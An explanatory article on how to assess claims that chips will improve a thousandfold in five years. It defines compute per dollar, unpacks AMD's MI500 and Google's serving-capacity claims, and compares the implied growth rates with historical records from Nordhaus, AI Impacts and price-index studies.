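# How to judge a claim that chips will improve a thousandfold in five years: trends in compute per dollar

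## What compute per dollar is and why forecasters track it

Compute per dollar is the amount of calculation that a dollar spent on computer chips buys. It has grown exponentially for most of a century, and people in the industry sometimes predict that it will soon grow much faster. In August 2020 Raja Koduri, then Intel's chief architect, promised "1000x in compute by 2025" in a keynote at the Hot Chips conference (Cutress, 2020, *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog*). A headline turned this into a claim that chips would improve a thousandfold in five years.

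### Operations, speed and precision

A chip is a piece of silicon with up to billions of transistors, tiny electrical switches that can be arranged to add and multiply numbers. A clock signal sets the pace. Most of the arithmetic in AI uses numbers with a fractional part, which computers store as a string of digits and a scale, much like scientific notation. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it can do per second, written FLOP/s. The word "compute" can be confusing because people use it for both the total FLOP needed to train an AI system and the rate at which a chip performs them.

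Manufacturers calculate a chip's peak speed by multiplying its number of arithmetic units by the operations each can do per second. For example, an imaginary chip with 10,000 units, each doing two operations per tick of a clock that ticks 1.5 billion times a second, has a peak of 10,000 × 2 × 1.5 billion, or 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Real programs run slower because the units sit idle while they wait for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a program achieves. In 2023, the magazine Asterisk put it at 30 to 75% at best for training AI models.

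Chips specialised for this sort of arithmetic are called accelerators. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing images and do many simple calculations at once. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another kind. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the inputs to AI, lists more than 180 accelerators.

An accelerator's peak speed depends on precision, the number of bits (zeros and ones) that represent each number. FP32 uses 32 bits and is accurate to about seven decimal digits. FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 16, 8 and 4 bits. Each is less precise than the one before, but needs smaller circuits and moves less data. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives that chip's peak as 4,500 trillion FLOP/s at FP8 and 9,000 trillion at FP4. If a company quotes last year's chip at FP8 and this year's at FP4, the change in precision alone doubles the figure.

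Multiplying the speed by the number of bits removes this effect. For the B200, 4,500 × 8 and 9,000 × 4 both come to 36,000 trillion bit-operations per second. But this correction can understate a real gain. According to SemiAnalysis, leading open models now run at FP4 with nearly twice the output per chip and accuracy that is hard to tell from FP8, so most of the doubling is real for anyone running those models. Gains from shrinking the format will soon run out, because four bits can be halved only twice before one bit remains. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises "Huang's law", a popular claim of very fast GPU progress, for mixing formats from FP16 down to FP4, and finds that the resulting estimate is nearly double its own.

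### Dividing by the price

Price-performance, the more formal name for compute per dollar, is speed divided by price. The H100, an Nvidia accelerator on sale since 2022, makes a convenient example. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses round figures of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and $30,000:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ $30,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar

Each dollar spent on an H100 buys about 33 billion operations per second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a dollar's worth of H100 running at full speed does roughly 10¹⁸ operations in a year.

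The division is simple, but choosing the numbers is harder. Comparisons across years need prices in constant dollars. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* restates launch prices in 2024 dollars using the US Consumer Price Index. Prices also change after launch. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025; after inflation, the same chip design offered 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023.

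Speed alone is a poor measure of a chip's value because faster chips usually cost more. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's GB300 with the P100 of 2016 and finds roughly 200 times the performance, adjusted for precision, at about 5.5 times the price, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, a large gain but less than a fifth of the gain in performance alone.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

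Moore's law, often cited in discussions of chips getting cheaper, describes growth in the number of components per chip rather than in compute per dollar. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package more thinly, but beyond some number so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild, observed that this number had been doubling every year and expected it to reach about 65,000 by 1975.

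Moore based his forecast on five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The forecast held up well enough that in 1975 he renewed it at a slower pace, a doubling every two years, which is the version most people know. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) found that chips were about 15-fold behind this later version by 2018.

Moore's original statement did include a cost, but it was the cost of a component. Compute per dollar also depends on how fast the components work and how much useful arithmetic a designer gets out of them, so it can improve even when components don't get cheaper. Asterisk, citing estimates from a consultancy, reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen, yet a dollar has continued to buy more computing. People still confuse Moore's law with growth in compute per dollar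 because the two rates have often been similar. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) notes that Moore's law leaves out the speed of computation, but that FLOP/s per dollar has grown at roughly the same rate.

For three decades, a second regularity turned more transistors into faster computers. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked it out in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). When engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of κ and lower its voltage by the same factor, its current also falls by a factor of κ and it switches κ times faster. Power is voltage times current, so the power each transistor uses falls by a factor of κ². Its area falls by the same factor, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

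When κ is 1.4, which corresponds to about one generation of manufacturing, twice as many transistors fit in the same space and each runs 1.4 times faster. Together they can do up to 2.8 times as much switching with the same electricity and cooling.

The paper already contained the reason this would end. A transistor never switches off completely, so a little current leaks through. The leak falls as the voltage drops below the level that turns the transistor on, but the rate depends on temperature and does not improve as transistors shrink. Each cut in the turn-on voltage therefore multiplies the leakage. The leak was too small to matter at first, but by the mid-2000s it was large enough that designers could no longer lower voltages in step with size. If the voltage stays constant while κ is 1.4 and the clock speeds up as before, the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

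Designers responded by no longer raising clock speeds. The Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore’s Law* (2020) dates the plateau in clock speeds to 2005. Hennessy and Patterson date the end of Dennard scaling somewhat later, with a marked slowdown in 2007 and a near stop by 2012. Since then, designers have mostly used extra transistors to run more operations in parallel, which suits AI unusually well because its arithmetic consists largely of multiplications that do not depend on one another's results.

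Dennard scaling is a rule about chips' power and heat, not their price. Its end made progress harder but didn't determine how fast compute per dollar improves, so forecasters have to measure that rate.

### From dollars to training runs

AI forecasters want the rate because training compute, the total FLOP that go into building a model, is among the best predictors of how capable the model will be. A developer that runs N chips for T seconds, each with peak speed P and utilisation u, gets

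training compute = N × T × P × u

To bring in money, suppose that each chip costs p dollars and works for L seconds before its owner retires it. A run that occupies N chips for T seconds uses up the fraction T/L of their lives, so its share of the purchase cost is N × p × T/L. Call this the spending, S. Substituting gives

training compute = S × (P/p) × L × u

P/p is price-performance. If chips last about as long as they used to, training compute is proportional to spending times price-performance times utilisation, and the growth factors multiply in the same way.

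If an H100 with the figures above is used for four years at 40% utilisation, each dollar spent on it buys about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ useful operations. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then cost about $60 million in chips.

| Price-performance | Chip cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run | What $60 million of chips buys |
|---|---|---|
| H100 level | $60 million | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10 times better | $6 million | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 1,000 times better | $60,000 | 10²⁹ FLOP |

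A tenfold gain moves the run from the budget of a large company to that of a well-funded start-up, and a thousandfold gain makes it affordable for a single university research group. The right-hand column matters more for the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of leading language models is growing fivefold a year. At that pace, it would grow a thousandfold in a little over four years. Chips that improved that much would supply all of that growth with no increase in spending.

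The table counts only chips, which in one way makes the thousandfold case look stronger than it is. *GATE* says a large run also needs cooling, power delivery, fast links between chips, electricity, maintenance and specialised staff. Suppose these add $40 million to the $60 million for chips. If the same chips became 1,000 times cheaper, the total would fall from $100 million to about $40 million, a factor of 2.5. If instead each chip did 1,000 times the work for the same power, the developer would need far fewer chips, and most of the other costs would shrink too. *GATE* adds that the price per unit of compute rises when the whole world tries to buy a lot of it at once, because the supply chain cannot expand smoothly.

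Forecasters use compute per dollar to convert spending into compute and compute into spending. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, predict the length of tasks that AI systems will be able to complete, measured by the time a human needs. Their web tool takes a future path of spending in dollars and converts it to FLOP, assuming that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. An error in that rate compounds every year and affects the forecast. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) divides the growth in training compute, fivefold a year, by the growth in hardware price-performance, 1.4-fold a year, to infer that investment grew about 3.6-fold a year. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5-fold a year for the growth in training costs.

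### Better chips, more chips, better software

By these figures, little of the growth in AI's computing power comes from better chips. A company can truthfully announce ten times more compute because its chips are better, because it bought more of them, or because its programs waste less. Only better or cheaper chips raise compute per dollar in the sense used here.

Higher spending has contributed more to the growth in AI computing power than better performance per dollar has. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count, while performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the growth due to higher spending, roughly 1.7-fold a year. In a separate study of the largest training runs since 2018, Epoch AI found that speed per chip rose 1.41-fold a year,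 the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the runs 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where such factors add up, faster chips account for only about a quarter of the combined growth. Part of that quarter also reflects higher spending, since the faster chips cost more.

Software can get more out of the same hardware without changing the chip's specifications. Koduri's keynote gave an example of a speed-up of over 100 times on one unchanged processor, comparing code in Python, a convenient but slow programming language, with code that uses the processor's specialised instructions. A program can gain that speed-up only once. The keynote was largely about this kind of improvement, and Intel's *Watch Raja Koduri’s ‘No Transistor Left Behind’ Keynote at Hot Chips 2020* describes its subject as designing hardware and software together. *There’s Plenty of Room at the Top*, a paper from the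 same year, predicts that much of the progress after Moore's law will come from such work, but that the gains will be uneven and sporadic.

Better algorithms also make a result cheaper, because they reach it with fewer operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, from algorithmic efficiency, which determines how good a model those operations can produce. Its example is an image classifier that is right 93% of the time on ImageNet, a standard test. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, at least a 200-fold fall. The price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, or fourfold over the period. Better algorithms halved the operations needed every nine months, a reduction of about 40-fold. Together these give a 160-fold fall in cost,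 close to the observed one, and algorithms account for nearly three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. Someone who looked only at the training costs might have concluded that chips had improved 200-fold, when they had improved about fourfold.

To judge a thousandfold claim, a forecaster therefore first establishes which quantity is supposed to grow, and by when. The forecaster then converts the claim to a yearly rate, compares that rate with the long record and with AI chips since 2006, and breaks the promised gain into its sources. Past thousandfold gains and the remaining physical and economic room for improvement are the basis for judging whether an exception to the trend is plausible. The forecaster can score a claim whose date has passed, like Koduri's, and assign a probability to one that is still open.

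## Pinning down what is being claimed

A multiple such as "1,000 times" has no definite meaning until someone says what is being multiplied. That choice can affect the multiple more than the technology does. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI accelerators, sold the MI355X chip in 2025 and followed it with the MI455X in 2026. The newer product is between 1.5 and 36 times better, depending on the comparison.

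| Comparison of MI455X with MI355X | Gain |
|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 1.5x |
| Peak FP4 speed of a full rack (72 new chips, 128 old ones) | 2.3x |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 2.9x |
| Peak FP4 speed per chip | 4x |
| Measured output per chip, running one language model | 34x |
| Peak FP4 speed of a 72-chip rack against an 8-chip server | 36x |

The memory and per-chip speed figures come from AMD's white paper on the new chip. The measured output comes from the press release AMD (2026) issued at the chip's launch in July, and the number of chips in the older rack comes from Converge Digest's *AMD lays out full stack vision for AI infrastructure*. The full-rack comparison is the fourfold gain per chip times 72/128, and the last row is the same fourfold gain times the ninefold increase in the number of chips. None of the six figures accounts for price.

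### Which performance

Peak and delivered performance can grow at different rates. Suppose an old chip reaches 50% of its peak on some program, and a new chip with ten times the peak reaches only 30% of its own. The new chip runs the program 10 × 30/50, or six, times as fast.

AMD's 34-fold figure, by contrast, is much larger than the fourfold rise in peak performance. It counts tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces. If each token takes the same number of operations on both chips, the new chip uses about 8.5 times as large a share of its peak. Faster links between chips may explain much of this, since AMD says that linking 72 chips greatly speeds up models too large for an 8-chip server. But AMD measured the gain on a single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and another model could give a very different ratio.

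Gains in separate parts of a chip don't multiply together. Imagine a program that spends half its time on arithmetic and the other half waiting for memory. With arithmetic 4 times faster and memory 2.9 times faster, the running time falls to

0.5/4 + 0.5/2.9 ≈ 0.30 of what it was

The program runs about 3.4 times faster, well short of the 11.6 that comes from multiplying the two gains.

Precision can change the answer even more, so the useful comparison is at the precision the buyer will run. AMD gives the MI455X a peak of 40,260 trillion FLOP/s at FP4, 20,130 trillion at FP8 and 5,030 trillion at FP16. The H100 reaches roughly 1,000 trillion at FP16. An advertisement could compare FP4 on the MI455X with FP16 on the H100 and call the newer chip 40 times as fast, while a customer who needs FP16 on both would see a factor of five. In bit-operations per second, which multiply speed by the number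 of bits in the format, the 40-fold gain shrinks to about tenfold. That is still more than five because AMD improved the short formats more than the long ones. On this chip, moving from FP16 to FP8 halves the bits but quadruples the speed.

Sparsity can add another factor of two. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so a chip can save time by skipping those multiplications. The zeros usually have to fall in a fixed pattern, such as two in every four numbers, and a model benefits only if its developers have made it fit that pattern. Manufacturers often publish a "sparse" peak that is double the ordinary, "dense" one. Converge Digest gives the MI355X 20,000 trillion FLOP/s at FP4, but AMD's claim of a fourfold gain implies only about 10,000 trillion. Counting sparsity in one figure but not the other would produce this gap. In line with the higher figure, TweakTown's *AMD's confirms Instinct MI400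 series AI GPUs drop in 2026* describes the same step between generations as a doubling.

### Chip, rack or fleet

Even "chip" is ambiguous, because manufacturers now put several pieces of silicon in one package. Tom's Hardware's *AMD preps Mega Pod with 256 Instinct MI500 AI GPUs, Verano CPUs* describes a planned Nvidia system, the NVL576, with 144 packages of four computing pieces each. Counting each package as a chip, rather than each piece, makes the system's speed per chip four times as high.

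A rack, which is a cabinet of linked chips, is a reasonable unit of comparison because large models run across many chips at once, so the links affect how useful each chip is. The 128 chips in AMD's older rack sat in groups of eight, with slower connections between the groups. The newer rack, called Helios, joins all 72 of its chips into one group that shares memory. The 2.3-fold gain in peak speed doesn't reflect this improvement, while the 36-fold gain over a single server overstates it because Helios has nine times as many chips. A fair comparison holds the number of chips, the price or the power constant. Nvidia's claim of a thousandfold gain over a decade is at least about single chips.

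Claims about the computing capacity of a company's whole fleet, or the world's, also include the effect of buying more chips. In January 2026, AMD (2026) projected that global computing capacity would grow from 100 zettaflops (10²³ FLOP/s) to more than 10 yottaflops (10²⁵ FLOP/s) in five years, a factor of 100. With enough money, that could happen without better chips. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, reported a price of $5 million to $5.5 million for a Helios rack, whose peak is 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at FP4. Adding 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s would take about 3.4 million such racks, costing about $18 trillion. The world is unlikely to spend that much, so AMD's projection probably also depends on better chips, but we can't tell from the factor of 100 how much better they would have to be.

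### Which cost

At the middle of the reported price range, a Helios rack provides about 5.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar at FP4, which is 17 times the H100 figure from the previous section. When both are measured at FP16, the gain is only about twofold. Both multiples somewhat understate AMD's advantage, because the rack's price includes processors, networking and cooling, whereas the $30,000 for an H100 covers only the chip.

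List prices are easy to find, but large buyers negotiate. AMD claimed in a July press release that another of its chips, the MI350P, produces up to 4.2 times as many tokens per second per dollar as the competition. According to a footnote, the comparison uses AMD's internal estimate of $327,238 for the AMD server and a manufacturer's online list price of $265,928 for an Nvidia-based server. If customers usually got 20% off the Nvidia server, a 4.2-fold lead over it would shrink to 3.4-fold.

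Compute per dollar can also be measured against the cost of making the chip, which differs from the price the buyer pays. Suppose a chip costs $6,000 to make and sells for $30,000, and then a competitor forces the price down to $15,000. Compute per dollar doubles for the buyer, although neither the chip nor the cost of making it has changed. It falls for the buyer when a shortage lets the seller raise its margin. Production cost tracks the technology more closely, but the price paid determines how much compute an AI developer can afford.

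Many developers rent their chips by the hour. Rental prices include electricity and the owner's profit, and they move with supply and demand. Based on its own projection of hourly prices, AMD claims that its Helios rack produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's competing rack. If the rent for Helios turned out 30% higher than projected and Nvidia's did not change, the advantage would disappear.

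Claims about performance per watt concern electricity, which usually costs much less than the chips. A $30,000 accelerator that draws one kilowatt, including cooling, uses about 35,000 kilowatt-hours in four years, which costs $2,800 at 8 cents each. A chip of the same price and speed that needed a tenth of the power would cut the combined cost from $32,800 to about $30,300, improving compute per dollar by 8%. Efficiency matters more where a data centre cannot get more power, because it then determines how many chips the owner can run.

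### Baselines, dates and intentions

An older baseline makes a new product look better. In AMD's white paper, the MI455X is four times as fast as the MI355X. Shilov, in *AMD says Instinct MI400X GPU is 10X faster than MI300X*, reported a tenfold gain for the same generation over AMD's 2023 chip, the MI300X. A fair baseline is the best comparable product on sale at the starting date, running well-tuned software. If the baseline was two years old at that date, part of the claimed gain came before the period being measured.

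"Up to" means the multiple is the best result and may be far from typical. For the 4.2-fold figure, AMD tested nine levels of demand, from 1 to 512 requests at a time, and reported the highest ratio.

The end date can be unclear too, because companies announce chips long before customers can buy them in quantity. AMD says its next generation, the MI500, will arrive in 2027. Tom's Hardware expects it late that year, with production of the full systems increasing in 2028. Someone who counts from the MI300X at the end of 2023 could therefore call the interval four years or five. Koduri's "by 2025" could similarly mean the beginning or the end of that year.

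It also matters whether a claim is a forecast, a target or a need. A forecast is a statement about what will happen, and it can be wrong. A target is something an organisation is trying to achieve, often set high on purpose. A need is what would have to happen for some other plan to work, and it can go unmet without anyone having predicted wrongly. AMD's projection of 100-fold growth in global capacity is partly a forecast of demand, but it also gives customers a reason to buy AMD's products. A company's statement about a chip it has already designed deserves more weight than any of these, because its engineers can simulate the chip before it is built.

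### AMD's thousandfold claim

AMD made such a claim at the CES trade show in January 2026, when it said in a press release that the MI500 was on track for "up to a 1,000x increase in AI performance" over the MI300X. Lisa Su, the chief executive, described this on stage as a gain over four years. Tom's Hardware's *AMD unwraps Instinct MI500 boasting 1,000X more performance versus MI300X* noted that the company had not exactly defined the comparison.

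A footnote to the press release partly defines the claim. AMD's engineers projected the peak theoretical performance of a rack of MI500s and compared it with that of an MI300X "platform". The comparison is therefore between a large system and a smaller one, although the main text reads as if it were between two chips.

The platform is presumably the standard server with eight MI300X chips. For the rack, Tom's Hardware relays an early plan, obtained by SemiAnalysis, for a system of 256 MI500s. The plan could change, and AMD has not confirmed it. If it is right, the number of chips supplies

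256 ÷ 8 = 32x

and the improvement left for each chip is

1,000 ÷ 32 ≈ 31x

Lower precision probably accounts for some of the remainder. The MI300X has no FP4 mode, so AMD may have compared FP4 on the new chip with FP8 or FP16 on the old one. If halving the bits per number doubles speed, this accounts for another 2x or 4x and leaves a gain of roughly 16x or 8x per chip.

The result depends heavily on what AMD means by a rack. The planned system fills three cabinets, with 128 chips in each of the outer two and networking equipment in the middle one. AMD might have meant the whole system, a single cabinet, or a rack of 72 chips, as in Helios.

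| Chips in the MI500 rack | Gain from more chips | Gain left per chip | After allowing for FP8 to FP4 | After allowing for FP16 to FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 9x | 111x | 56x | 28x |
| 128 | 16x | 63x | 31x | 16x |
| 256 | 32x | 31x | 16x | 8x |

The MI455X, which is already in production, helps show which of these gains are believable. A reader's comment under the second Tom's Hardware article gives AMD's figure for the MI300X as 5,220 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 2,610 trillion without. Multiplying the figure without sparsity by 8 bits gives 20,880 trillion bit-operations per second. The same calculation for the MI455X at FP4 gives 161,040 trillion, 7.7 times as many.

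If the rack has 256 chips and AMD used FP16 for the baseline, an MI500 would hardly need to be faster than the MI455X. With 256 chips and an FP8 baseline, it would need to be twice as fast, which is ordinary for a new generation. With 72 chips and an FP8 baseline, it would need to be about seven times as fast as the MI455X, a chip only one year older, which would be extraordinary. AMD therefore most plausibly means a 256-chip rack, and could well meet its claim with one. Most of the thousandfold gain would then come from using more chips per system and lower-precision numbers.

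Later announcements do not settle the matter. The July press release names the new system Helios 500 and repeats the 2027 date, but gives neither the number of chips nor their speed. Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that the MI500 will come in larger linked groups than the MI455X, which counts against the 72-chip reading. Günsch's *AMD Instinct und Helios* reports that another generation, the MI600, will follow in 2028.

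The two press releases also omit the precision on each side, whether either figure includes sparsity, how much power the system will use and what it will cost. If AMD counted sparsity only for the new chip, the remaining gain halves again. The missing price matters most for compute per dollar. Helios costs about $73,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the rest of the rack. If an MI500 on the same basis costs three times as much as an MI300X did, a gain of 8x to 16x per chip becomes about 3x to 5x per dollar, compared with the 1,000x announced.

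### Google's thousandfold target

Google's claim from November 2025 has a similar multiple and time span but is about serving capacity. Amin Vahdat, who runs the company's AI infrastructure, told employees that the number of requests Google can serve must double every six months and reach "the next 1000x in four to five years". Fortune, citing CNBC's report of the meeting, describes serving capacity as the ability to keep Gemini and other AI products working well as more people use them, as distinct from the computing used to train models.

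Vahdat's numbers are roughly consistent. Doubling every six months gives a factor of 1,024 in five years, but only 256 in four. Reaching 1,000 in four years would require doubling about every 4.8 months.

According to CNBC, Google wants to do this at about the same cost and power. That is much harder than building a larger fleet, and closer to a claim about compute per dollar. But Google can also serve more people by improving its software or using smaller models. A company spokesperson told Fortune that the increase would come from hardware, software and more efficient models, "in addition to new investments".

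These investments complicate the promise of constant cost. If Google spent four times as much, it would need only a 250-fold gain per dollar. If it kept spending flat and its chips improved about 1.5-fold a year, the recent rate for AI chips, they would provide a factor of 7.6 in five years. Software and models would have to provide the remaining factor of about 130. So Google could reach its target without chips improving faster than they do now.

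The unit of serving capacity is also unclear. Shay Boloor, a market strategist interviewed by Fortune, points out that requests are becoming more complex and increasingly involve video. A system that performs 1,000 times as many operations might therefore answer far fewer than 1,000 times as many requests. Vahdat was also setting a goal for employees, so his statement is weak evidence that the goal is achievable, and missing it would not show that he had made a bad forecast.

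### Writing the claim down

A claim is ready for checking when someone can fill in every blank in this sentence:

> By [date], [a product that customers can buy] will have [number] times the [peak or delivered performance, on a stated task, at a stated precision, dense or sparse] per [chip, rack, watt or dollar, stating the type of price and which year's dollars] of [a named product at a named date], according to [a named source].

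AMD's claim most plausibly means: "By 31 December 2027, customers will be able to buy a 256-chip MI500 system whose peak dense speed in FP4 is 1,000 times that of an eight-chip MI300X server in FP8, according to AMD's specifications." Anyone could check that, but it has little bearing on compute per dollar. A thousandfold claim about compute per dollar would be more like: "By 31 December 2031, customers will be able to buy at least one accelerator with 1,000 times the peak dense FP8 speed per dollar paid, in 2026 money, of an MI455X in December 2026, according to Epoch AI."

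## Converting the claim to a growth rate and comparing it with the long record

Once a claim names a multiple M and a number of years T, anyone can turn it into a doubling time and compare it with past progress. A quantity that doubles every D years goes through T/D doublings in T years, so

M = 2^(T/D)

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for D gives

D = T × ln 2 / ln M

For a thousandfold gain in five years, the doubling time D is 5 × 0.693/6.908, or 0.50 years, so compute per dollar would have to double every six months. The yearly growth factor is the fifth root of 1,000, or 3.98, which is roughly a fourfold improvement every year for five years. A quicker way to estimate the doubling time is to divide the five years by ten, because 1,000 is very nearly ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

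| Doubling time | Growth per year | Gain in five years | Time to reach 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 1.32x | 4x | 25 years |
| 2 years | 1.41x | 5.7x | 20 years |
| 1.7 years | 1.50x | 7.7x | 17 years |
| 1.4 years | 1.64x | 12x | 14 years |
| 1 year | 2x | 32x | 10 years |
| 0.5 years | 4x | 1,000x | 5 years |

The two-year row matches the rate that Pilz and colleagues give for AI accelerators between 2006 and 2021, and the 1.7-year row is close to the more recent rate for AI chips. Halving the doubling time squares the gain, so someone who thinks chips might improve twice as fast as usual should expect about 32x in five years, still far below 1,000x.

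The effect of a small error in the doubling time grows with the length of the forecast. Suppose the true figure is 2 years and a forecaster uses 1.7. The forecast is 36% too high after five years, 3.4 times too high after 20 and 6.3 times too high after 30. Errors in the data, by contrast, matter most over short periods. If one chip's peak speed counts sparsity and another's doesn't, the comparison is off by a factor of two. This changes the yearly growth factor by 41% over two years, 15% over five years and 1.4% over 50 years. It is therefore better to begin with the long record, even though its oldest figures are rough.

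### Nordhaus's two centuries

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 computing devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He measured speed relative to a person with pencil and paper who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

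No single test works for machines this different. Nordhaus measured the oldest ones by how long they took to add. In one of his sources, a 1909 report, the Burroughs company timed a clerk with and without its adding machine and found the machine six times as fast. For computers built between the Second World War and about 1975, he mostly used a formula that combines arithmetic speed with memory size and the length of the numbers. For later ones he used benchmarks, standard sets of programs that include a chess player and a model of air pollution. He then chained the measures into one index.

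Errors can build up through chaining, so he checked the result directly. A colleague had an ordinary PC do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person in this test and 410 billion times as fast by the chained index, which is very good agreement over such a wide range.

To estimate the cost of computation, Nordhaus spread the price of each machine over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, 10% depreciation and a real interest rate of 10%. He added operating costs and adjusted for inflation. On this measure, computation became about seven trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006. Almost all of the fall came after 1944, where he places a break in the trend.

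His growth rates are logarithmic, so a rate of r multiplies a quantity by e^r each year. A rate of 69.3% means doubling every year, and a thousandfold gain in five years requires a rate of 138%. The table converts his rates into the terms used above.

| Period | Logarithmic growth per year | Doubling time | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century | 1.03x |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 9.5x |
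| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 8.4x |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 6.1x |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 2.9x |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 0.93 years | 41x |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 21x |
| *Needed for the claim* | *138%* | *0.5 years* | *1,000x* |

In the best decade, compute per dollar grew 41x in five years, about a twenty-fourth of the claimed gain. At that rate, a thousandfold gain took a little over nine years. That decade was the heyday of the personal computer, when Dennard scaling still made every new generation of transistors faster as well as smaller.

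The 41x is an average over ten years, so growth may have been faster in some five-year stretch within the decade. The measured rate also depends on the benchmark. For 1992–2002, Nordhaus compared his index with WorldBench, a set of tests that a computer magazine ran on PCs. His index grew 62% a year and WorldBench 52%, which, compounded continuously, come to 22x and 13x in five years.

Nordhaus's prices are also for whole computers, so they may understate progress in the chips. In late 2005, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 Intel processor, and the rest of the price covered items such as the disk drive, the case and the software. He estimates that excluding these extras would raise the yearly price fall over four decades only from 45% to 48%, which would increase a five-year gain by about a sixth.

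Growth rates vary too much between decades to treat any one decade's rate as normal. Compute per dollar grew about 3x in five years at one decade's rate and 41x at the next decade's. Nordhaus could not explain why progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Other records, and the fastest five years

*Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, compares an earlier version of Nordhaus's figures with three other collections. Since the 1940s, the number of simple instructions per second that a dollar buys has grown tenfold about every five years. FLOP/s per dollar has grown more slowly, tenfold every 7.7 years, or 4.5x in five. In the 25 years to the mid-2010s, both measures grew faster, tenfold every four years, or 18x in five. From 2011 to 2017, the pace fell to tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 2x to 3x in five.

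Two of these four collections rest on data gathered by the roboticist Hans Moravec, so together they provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests. AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* also notes that the historical records seem to disagree with one another, perhaps because of bad conversions between different measures of performance. It is therefore safer to use growth rates within one series than to compare levels across series.

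The fastest-falling price series AI Impacts found is a Wikipedia list of the cheapest hardware able to do a billion FLOP/s. Prices fell by a factor of about 500,000 in the 18 years from 1997, or 38x every five years. AI Impacts calls the list dubious. Its researchers spent half an hour trying to substantiate the 2015 entry but couldn't, and the listed price was less than a tenth of any they found elsewhere. If that entry is ten times too cheap, the rate drops to 20x every five years.

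Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 for CPUs, the general-purpose chips that run most software. They matched benchmark scores to the launch prices of individual chips and found a steep slowdown. Averaged over four benchmarks, the five-year gain in performance per dollar was 9.4x in 2000–05, 2.8x in 2005–15 and 1.2x in 2015–22. The largest five-year gain on any single benchmark was about 20x, in 2000–05, for running many floating-point tasks at once.

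Their percentages are easy to misread because they are in base-10 logarithms, whereas Nordhaus uses natural ones. Their average for 2000–05 is 19.5% a year, which means growth by a factor of 10^0.195, or 57% a year. A reader who took 19.5% for an ordinary percentage would calculate a five-year gain of 2.4x, about a quarter of the true figure.

Economists also track processors through price indexes, which try to count a better chip at the same price as a price cut. The official US index has probably missed much of the recent progress. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, estimate that processor prices fell 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, while the official index fell only 8%. Over five years, the first rate gives buyers 17 times as much for their money and the second 1.5 times. The 2017 version of the paper traces the problem to a change at Intel,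 which largely stopped cutting the list prices of older chips. The official method follows each chip's price from month to month, so it recorded almost no change even as better chips arrived at similar prices.

In the 1990s Intel did cut its prices, and those years contain the fastest five-year stretch in any of these records. According to *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, a quality-adjusted index of Intel's processor prices fell 24% a quarter between 1993 and 1999. Over 20 quarters,

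(1/0.76)²⁰ ≈ 240

That is a doubling of value for money every seven and a half months, close to the six months the claim requires. But about three of the 24 percentage points came from Intel's falling profit margins, which cannot shrink indefinitely. The remaining 21% a quarter compounds to about 110x in five years, between two and three times the gain in Nordhaus's best decade. Buyers of whole computers gained less, 21x to 41x at Nordhaus's rates for the same years.

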